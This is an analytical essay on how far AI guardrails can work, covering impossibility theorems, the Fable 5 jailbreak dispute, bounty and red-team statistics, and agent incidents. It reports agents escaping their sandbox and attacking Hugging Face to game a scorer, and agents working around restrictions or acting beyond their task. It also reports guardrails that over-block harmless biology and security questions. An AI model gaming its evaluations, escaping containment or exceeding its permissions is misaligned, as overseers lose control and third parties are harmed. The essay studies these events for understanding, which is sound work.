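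Vassilev's conclusion is still probably true of any useful chatbot. His better argument is that requests can be ambiguous. His example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A guardrail that sees only those words can't reliably tell them apart, so it has to refuse some honest people or help some dishonest ones.

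### What other theorems rule out

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem, an older result that rules out any general procedure for telling whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does. To see why, suppose a verifier could correctly predict whether any AI will always behave. An opponent could then build an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on itself and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

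The theorem rules out a verifier that works on any arbitrary AI, but engineers don't have to accept every possible AI. Melo and colleagues say engineers can build systems from parts they have already proved safe. They also describe a simple design in which a "judge" program checks each answer and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. If the judge is always right, and both the AI and the judge always finish running, the system never gives a bad answer.

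This design is essentially a chatbot with an output classifier. So the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect finite guardrail if someone can write a perfect judge. Writing one is difficult because of ambiguity and because harm is hard to define.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, is more careful about which mistakes are unavoidable. In the paper's scenario, an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. A program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden action. If a program does open the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm it by watching the program run. But no rulebook whose verdicts a machine can check will approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

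Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians hadn't settled the conjecture when he wrote, so no gatekeeper could certify the program as safe. Adding rules doesn't solve the general problem, because any correct rulebook n bits long fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. A time limit solves it in principle, because the gatekeeper then only has to determine whether the program opens the safe in its first hour. For some programs, though, that takes nearly as much computing as running them for the hour.

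Pérez-Acle says he is neither claiming that deployed agents fail nor giving a probability of harm. He also simulated 2.2 million random programs and describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical". This is only partly reassuring, because guardrails do face adversaries. But most jailbreaks are very different from the attacks in his theorems, where the adversary writes programs that contain unsolved puzzles or a copy of the gatekeeper.

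He also shows that a gatekeeper can avoid the problem by dividing programs into those it must allow, those it must refuse, and a middle group it may treat either way. If the middle group is big enough, a checkable list can include everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. For a chatbot, the middle group would contain harmless requests that the company accepts will sometimes be refused. Anthropic's "safety margin" is a rough version of this approach, but it has no such proof behind it.

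### Perfection and cost

None of these theorems gives a failure rate. A guardrail that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten billion both count as imperfect under the theorems, although the difference would matter to customers.

The analogy with perpetual motion fails here because a guardrail can be useful without being perfect. A wheel that came within 0.01% of perpetual motion would still be useless as a source of free energy, because it wouldn't produce any. But a guardrail that stopped 99.99% of attacks would be nearly as useful as a perfect one for many purposes, though perhaps not for preventing a pandemic.

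Heat engines are a better comparison. Under the second law of thermodynamics, no engine can turn all its heat into work, but engineers have still built very useful ones. They can also use the law to calculate an engine's maximum efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 600°C and gives it off at 27°C can turn at most about 66% of the heat into work. Nobody has an equivalent formula for guardrails, so nobody knows how close today's are to the limit.

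Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, so he concludes that defenders can still make the search harder, with the aim that finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. He recommends that organisations constantly red-team and repair their systems, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Suppose a skilled team needs three months to find a jailbreak, and the company closes it a week after the first use. A gang that expects to steal less in that week than it would pay the team won't bother. A terrorist, or a government that wants to sabotage a power grid, may not care about the cost. The calculation also changes if someone posts the jailbreak online, because everyone else then gets it free. The price of finding a jailbreak is therefore informative only if we also know how long the jailbreak keeps working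 and how many people can use it.

A seller who promises a guardrail that nobody can ever break deserves the suspicion a patent examiner has for perpetual motion. Making a guardrail slow and expensive to break is ordinary engineering, and a buyer can ask for figures to support that claim.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic described its goal in similar terms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the company said its staff and outside researchers had tested the model for jailbreaks. It also warned that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", and said it had focused on making jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce.

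The guardrails mattered because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A jailbreak that removed enough of Fable 5's guardrails could give the public something close to Mythos 5.

On 12 June, a few days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide,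 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

Anthropic said in the statement Willison (2026) quoted that the letter contained no specific details of the government's national security concern. But Axios reported that the administration was worried about Chinese access to Mythos and had reacted to a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose company had found a jailbreak. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's product.

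WIRED reported on 17 June that the administration wanted Fable 5 to stay offline unless Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its guardrails. According to AINauten's summary of that report, *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, officials feared that Fable 5 could expose Mythos 5's blocked abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some safeguards. The agency's finding might be the government's strongest evidence, but without details outsiders can't tell which safeguards it disabled or what the model then did.

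An excerpt of the WIRED report on traeai also describes a less absolute demand. Unnamed sources said that neither the NSA nor the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had enough staff to chase every jailbreak in every model. The administration therefore thought that Anthropic should keep testing all its frontier models and report the jailbreaks it found. A company could meet this demand, which is close to what Vassilev recommends, but no company could show that its guardrails were impossible to bypass. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, had announced Vassilev's work on 9 June, three days before the department's letter.

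Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the order. He had spoken to technical staff involved and said Amazon's findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. If he was right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep those abilities from attackers, who could get them elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings. She said they involved prompts meant to support defensive security work and didn't show mass exploitation of the model.

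Attackers and defenders use the same skills. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that a software flaw is real. Security teams use these to understand and fix a flaw, but a criminal could use one to break in. Moussouris said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Even if she is right, the jailbreak could still have been harmful.

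Anthropic also brought in a well-known bug hunter to assess Amazon's concerns, and the administration portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". The administration could fairly have objected that Anthropic chose its own assessor, but the researcher's politics had no bearing on what the jailbreak could do.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that Fable 5's guardrails were meant to ensure that people can't use it to create cyberattacks, and that someone bypassed the restriction within days. One bypass would have disproved a promise that cyberattacks were impossible, but Anthropic warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed. The more useful questions are therefore how much a bypass exposed and how much work it took.

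In this dispute, it was the government that asked for the perpetual motion machine. A standard that no model can meet amounts to a ban on releasing models. Moussouris wrote that no new frontier models could come out under it. A ban might be the right policy if the danger were great enough. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he would pause AI development until developers had the necessary safety tools, and that the pause would be permanent if those tools proved impossible. He says openly that his condition may never be met, but a government that sets an impossible condition without saying so gives companies a reason to claim that they have met it.

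Anthropic brought Fable 5 back without a perfect guardrail. When it announced the return on 30 June, it offered a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique and promised to respond immediately to the most severe jailbreaks. If Moussouris was right about the prompts, the classifier now blocks some defenders who are trying to fix their own software.

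## What tests and incidents show about guardrails

To judge how useful an imperfect guardrail is, testers measure the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that get through), the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks), and the time or money an attacker needs to find a jailbreak.

### How to read the three measures

Attackers can try again, so even a low attack success rate may offer little protection. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

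1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

At ten seconds each, 300 attempts take 50 minutes. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. Account monitoring helps because banning the attacker after 20 attempts cuts the chance of success to about 18%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

Even a low false refusal rate can block many harmless requests. A guardrail that blocks 0.5% of harmless requests will block 50,000 out of ten million. If the same traffic contains 100 dangerous requests and the guardrail catches them all, it blocks 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. That might be well worth it to stop dangerous questions about nerve agents, but not to stop questions about swearing.

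The effort a jailbreak takes is easier to compare with what an attacker might gain, but it depends on who is attacking. A specialist may do in an hour what a beginner gives up on after a month.

A developer can improve any of these figures by letting another get worse. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index meant to prevent this. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

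### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

Sander Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrails don't work and make their buyers overconfident. He ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. He mainly criticizes firms that sell filters to other businesses. In what he calls a somewhat speculative account, a salesman runs an automated attack on a client's chatbot. The attack always succeeds because every current model has weaknesses, and the salesman then offers a filter that supposedly catches almost everything.

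Testing a random sample of attacks is enough to estimate what share a guardrail catches, just as a pollster can estimate how a country will vote by asking 1,000 people. So it is a weak argument to say, as he does, that a claim to catch 99% of attacks means little because nobody could test every possible prompt.

Schulhoff's best argument is that vendors usually test a filter on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models, whereas a real attacker sees what the filter blocks and adjusts. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested guardrails and other defences with attacks that adapt in this way. The attacks succeeded far more often than the developers had reported.

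He also says guardrails don't deter attackers, because people in his live contests kept going even when a guardrail slowed them down. But contestants had come to attack the system and didn't risk arrest for it. A criminal who has to spend a week on a jailbreak, while the company monitors the account, might well do something else.

Schulhoff sells red-teaming courses and private security advice, so he gains if companies distrust filters and hire experts. However, some of his advice would cost his trade money. He tells most companies that they don't need to worry about jailbreaks, since a chatbot with no access to private data can't do much harm that its users couldn't do elsewhere. For agents that can do harm, he recommends limiting their permissions, so that an agent that only has to summarise emails can't send any.

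He also concedes that stopping a model from discussing a subject at all, such as chemical weapons, is easier than teaching an agent when to send an email. The developers' own guardrails against weapons are therefore a better test than the products he attacks of whether guardrails can ever work.

### Anthropic's trials of its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one such guardrail, the classifiers that block questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the contest with ten forbidden questions, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody won. But the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

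In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week with eight questions. It held for five days. By the end, four people had detailed answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week, although it could normally have fixed weaknesses as people found them.

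Willison objected that the earlier contest defined failure too strictly, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still be worrying. As a rough measure of partial success, 339 of the nearly 14,000 people who tried the public test, about 2.4%, got past at least one question. Some of those successes were probably harmless, because the first question was about safety precautions.

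Anthropic's later trials counted partial successes. Anthropic defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Its red teams found the following:

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
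| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Activation probe followed by a stronger check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some trials. So the newest version is probably better, but this comparison doesn't prove it.

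Four jailbreaks got the oldest version to answer all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only jailbreak that did this with the second version took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third version, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Evidently, a prize of this size doesn't attract all the best attackers, or doesn't get their best work.

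In early 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest version of its classifiers had produced no universal jailbreak. It now pays up to $35,000 for each new one through a standing programme that covers biological questions. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies, so a lack of payouts would be weaker evidence that the classifiers work than a lack of jailbreaks in a contest with an outside judge.

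A successful jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Anthropic tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a graduate-level science test dropped from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Someone following instructions from a model that impaired could easily fail. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak might reduce accuracy less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find one.

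### Too strict or too loose

In January 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote with Katie Conrad that nearly any guardrail must be neither too restrictive nor too permissive, and that none had managed it. In June 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5, Marcus wrote in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic* that this was still true. He blames the technology, which he says predicts the next word and wasn't built for safety. In his view, society must either curtail language models until something better comes along or live with the consequences.

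Making a classifier stricter blocks more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both errors. Anthropic's 2025 version added about 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the newest version refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. In ten million harmless requests, that is about 38,000 extra refusals for the 2025 version and 5,000 refusals for the newest. Over the same period, the rate at which red teams found serious weaknesses did not rise, and may have fallen.

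This progress was in a narrow field, and people can discuss most chemistry without asking how to make a nerve agent. In biology and computer security, harmless and harmful questions are harder to tell apart. Fable 5 matched Marcus and Conrad's description almost perfectly when it came out. Its guardrails blocked nearly all biology questions, yet Amazon still got it to produce security work that Anthropic had meant to restrict. Anthropic later loosened the biology filters, so the launch settings weren't the best that the technology allowed. It remains doubtful that anyone can build guardrails for computer security that rarely block harmless requests and rarely allow harmful ones.

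### How long experts need

Anthropic chose the rules and graded the results in its own trials, but the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell a model, has tested several companies' guardrails. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose guardrails they attacked. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no guardrails.

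Bypassing the guardrails of the best-defended systems now takes much more effort than it used to. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older model, but more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to get past the newer one's guardrails. That is about 40 times as much time, and the institute expects a novice to need far more.

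This is good evidence against the view that guardrails do nothing, but it compares only two models, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Xander Davies of the institute said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team needed about 5 hours to break one model on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A company that advertised the five-hour figure without naming the subject would badly mislead customers.

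The institute tested whether more capable models are harder to fool, using attacks from a large public contest on AI agents that it ran with the security firm Gray Swan. Differences in the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. These results support Schulhoff's doubt that smarter models would solve the problem on their own.

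Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation matters because a guardrail that takes a person seven tedious hours to break may take a program much less effort.

Guardrails can delay determined experts, but nobody has shown that they can keep them out. A delay of hours helps if the company notices the attack and closes the account in that time. It helps much less against someone who needs only one good answer or can spread the work over many accounts. But seven hours of skilled work may be a serious obstacle for a terrorist group without an expert of its own.

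### What a cheap attack can do

Most people who misuse a chatbot aren't experts. They ask outright or copy a trick from a forum, and many presumably give up when it doesn't work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, produced the closest thing to a fair comparison of how well models resist these low-effort attacks.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) tested four leading models on requests for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, among other subjects. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines common jailbreaks and sent each model several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a subject.

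FAR.AI broke the guardrails of Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on every subject for $58, and on cyberattacks alone for $24. Breaking the guardrails of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok.

These prices are for one set of tools and assume an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI says that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The attacker also mattered for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's toolkit failed to break the Sol version, but specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, who had privileged access, kept breaking GPT-5.6, often within hours. Both results can be right because FAR.AI deliberately tested common attacks, while the specialists looked for new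 ones.

A separate study in June, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tried four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and the related Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the researchers warned that overall averages understate the remaining weakness. FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 "held" applies only to its own attacks and to jailbreaks that work across most of a subject.

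FAR.AI's technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), recommends that developers defend against combinations of common attacks and add layers of defense in case one fails. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known type that other companies already defend against. If so, it is hard to blame the limits of the technology for how easily Grok and Gemini were jailbroken. That would also count against Marcus's claim that the problem lies with generative AI rather than with particular companies, at least for crude attacks.

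The best guardrails have therefore shown good protection against casual misuse in the few subjects that companies defend most heavily. The public gets less protection than this suggests, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. That matters more if the model with weaker guardrails is good enough to help, and all four of these were leading models.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. This makes most of a developer's guardrails ineffective. The user can switch off the classifiers, nobody monitors the account, and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer. The institute found that basic techniques can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Artificial Analysis tests open models without outside classifiers for its index because a motivated attacker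 would run them that way.

Filtering the training text is more promising, since a user can't easily restore what a model never learned. The institute described early evidence that leaving out certain harmful material can prevent a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, but said nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is in practice. Filtering is also less effective at preventing a skill like hacking, which is closely related to ordinary programming.

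Open models also limit how long the guardrails on closed models protect people. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, a closed model released in July will have an open equivalent by the following February.

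Software companies can still use those months, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to find and fix flaws before criminals get tools of the same quality. Preparing for a pandemic takes much longer than fixing software, so the same delay helps less in biology. A company that says its guardrails keep a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands should say for how long.

### People who aren't attacking anything

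Jailbreak trials measure what happens when someone tries to break a guardrail. A depressed teenager who talks to a chatbot every night isn't trying to do that. The danger for her is that the chatbot's replies gradually start to affirm her belief that her life isn't worth living. This can happen without a jailbreak, so the $14,000 price of a toolkit is irrelevant to her safety.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, the model might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This is a serious weakness because the people who talk to a chatbot the longest may include those who most need protection.

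A longer conversation would carry more risk of a harmful reply even if the guardrail never weakened. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one message in 1,000. Someone who sends 1,000 messages then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. A developer who tested only single messages would report a success rate of 99.9%. If the failure rate also rises during a conversation, the chance of receiving a harmful reply is higher than 63%.

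In *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI*, William Softky (2026) argued in October that the many lawsuits over harm from AI show that current safeguards aren't working. He believes AI systems "think" fluidly, through connected networks of information, and so can easily get around rigid rules. He proposes that companies make their guardrails more fluid too.

Lawsuits are weak evidence of how often guardrails fail, because a product with a huge number of users will attract suits even if it rarely harms anyone. But if the conversations that plaintiffs describe are genuine, they show that guardrails sometimes fail seriously. Softky's diagnosis fits written instructions better than it fits newer guardrails. Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples rather than following a fixed list of banned words, and they were harder to fool when they read a whole exchange in context. That result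 gives his remedy some support, although it comes from questions about weapons rather than conversations with distressed people.

There is much less public evidence here than for weapons. Anthropic's classifier trials and FAR.AI's leaderboard didn't cover self-harm. The new Artificial Analysis index does, but sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is left for a later version. Sycophancy is probably closer to what goes wrong when a chatbot encourages someone's paranoia. Developers have shown that they can make a chatbot suggest a hotline, but not that it will still behave well after three months of nightly conversation. A useful test would follow long conversations, with failure rates published by conversation length.

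### The break-in at Hugging Face

Guardrails for agents also have to restrain the AI system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep the agent off the internet and away from the other agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove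 confidential information from the report, but the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A few of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack refused to take part, but over 90% quickly joined in, often after reasoning that doing so was outside their task and unethical.

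The sandbox failed, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" it. The agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws. The models' training to avoid harm also failed in most of the agents that faced the choice. But the classifiers that protect OpenAI's customers and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble weren't running in this test.

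People at OpenAI missed the signs too. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what it meant. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts on 19 July led it to discover the next day that its agents were responsible. California's account differs somewhat, alleging that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but on either account OpenAI found out roughly a week late.

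OpenAI argues that its normal guardrails would have helped a great deal. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These claims are plausible but rather generous to OpenAI, because it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

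The break-in is strong evidence against any promise that OpenAI could contain its agents during testing, the subject of California's lawsuit. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's guardrails, because OpenAI had left most of those out.

### Other agents that went too far

Like OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute lost control of a test. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The institute had given them internet access to make the test realistic, and in a few runs they used it to act beyond their task.

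The guardrail missing in this case was a limit on where the agents could go. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began watching tests in real time and redesigned some of them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. One of the best outside testers of guardrails made a mistake similar to OpenAI's, which is uncomfortable, but the mistake doesn't affect the institute's measurements of jailbreaks.

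Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes cases where Claude acted on real websites without anyone intending it to, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal tests. The main guardrail that failed was the model's training to respect limits. The incidents don't contradict Anthropic's promises at the launch of Fable 5, which were about jailbreaks by users.

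A model that resists jailbreaks better doesn't necessarily act more safely as an agent. GPT-6 Astra refused a much larger share of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But in September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Because a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other, buyers need separate figures for how well it refuses harmful requests and how well it stays within its instructions.

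Monitoring is the usual safeguard against agents that may misbehave. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. It also says that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

Guardrails on autonomous agents have therefore shown the least protection relative to what the systems can do. Strict limits on tools and internet access are probably the best available defence, but OpenAI's agents got past limits that the company had tested, so people also need to monitor the agents. OpenAI now requires staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took days to get from their message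 board into Hugging Face's servers.

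## Whether capability claims and safety scores hold up

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face. This proved the capability claim that these models can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and refuted the safety claim that the sandbox would contain them.

One genuine success proves that a system can do something, but it is impossible to prove that it never will, however many tests it goes through without doing it. Buyers usually care most about whether a system does a task reliably. Reliability requires more than one success but not a perfect record, so it has to be measured as a rate, with the number of successes, the number of attempts and the tasks all reported.

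Being able to do a task is easily confused with doing it reliably. If an agent succeeds in 80% of independent attempts at a task, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A company that published only the 99.97% figure would be reporting accurately, but readers would not learn that the agent fails one attempt in five.

A model's failures matter less when someone can easily catch them before they do harm. A model that finds a correct proof in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts, and a proof-checking program can discard the failures. An airline, however, can't discard a refund that its chatbot has already paid to the wrong person. Extra attempts make it easier to show that a model can do something, but they also make it harder to ensure that a guardrail always holds,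 because an attacker needs it to fail only once.

Even a single success needs checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from one prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google hadn't clearly said how many tries the project took or whether people had stepped in. Students often write simple operating systems for their courses and post them online, so the agents may have copied one. Outsiders couldn't check because Google hadn't released the prompt, code or logs. The critics still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

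### The case that AI doesn't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They complained that even critics of AI tend to assume that products work and go straight to arguing about fairness. From a public database of more than 800 AI controversies, they picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures by cause.

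Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as detect criminality from a person's face. Others were badly engineered. Idaho's formula for disability assistance relied on records so faulty that its developers had to discard two thirds of them. Some sellers misdescribed what they sold, a practice called AI washing. ScaleFactor claimed that its AI could replace accountants, but former employees said that dozens of accountants were doing most of the work by hand. The harm could be severe. Michigan's automated system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy.

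Few of the paper's examples involve language models. In one that does, someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, and it returned a list of things not to do.

These cases show that AI products can fail badly, but not how often they fail, because the researchers collected only failures. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, nevertheless cites the paper as evidence that most rigorous research finds AI failing "at even basic tasks" in many cases. Critics who generalise from selected failures make the same mistake as companies that present hand-picked demonstrations as typical.

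Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticise AI more selectively in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, defines AI snake oil as applications that "do not (and perhaps cannot) work". They mostly mean predictive AI, which forecasts things like whether a defendant will skip a court date or a student will drop out. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes them as saying that such AI "will likely never work", because human behaviour is so hard to predict. But they say that generative AI, which produces text and images, has made "huge strides", so the book is poor support for calling ChatGPT a scam. MIT Sloan reported that Narayanan also told an audience at MIT that some tools work exactly as claimed and do harm because people misuse them.

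Bender and Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), calling "AI" itself "a marketing term". They argue that sellers use it to make people believe a product can do things that require human judgment, perception or creativity. The label covers systems that decide who gets a loan, sort photographs, recommend films, translate speech and write text, and grouping them together makes each seem more capable than it is.

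Their opening examples mostly involve technologies other than chatbots. Detroit police arrested two innocent people after false face-recognition matches. The Israeli military used a targeting system to find many more places to bomb. Teenagers use apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. These apps do use generative AI, but they are harmful because they work.

Bender and Hanna are right about the label "AI", but their point applies to critics as well. Critics who treat the failure of crime-prediction software as evidence against language models make the same mistake as buyers who trust that software because a language model succeeds at mathematics. Bender and Hanna also say some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. Those sellers may be badly wrong, but they aren't knowingly lying, so "con" is misleading in their case.

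Since these works came out, chatbots and agents have provided better examples of products that fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice and a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Both systems could do much of what their makers advertised, but users couldn't count on them to do it properly.

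### What computers and outsiders have checked

The strongest evidence of what AI can do comes from mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved how many operations the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, needs in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that the result has a machine-checked proof. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

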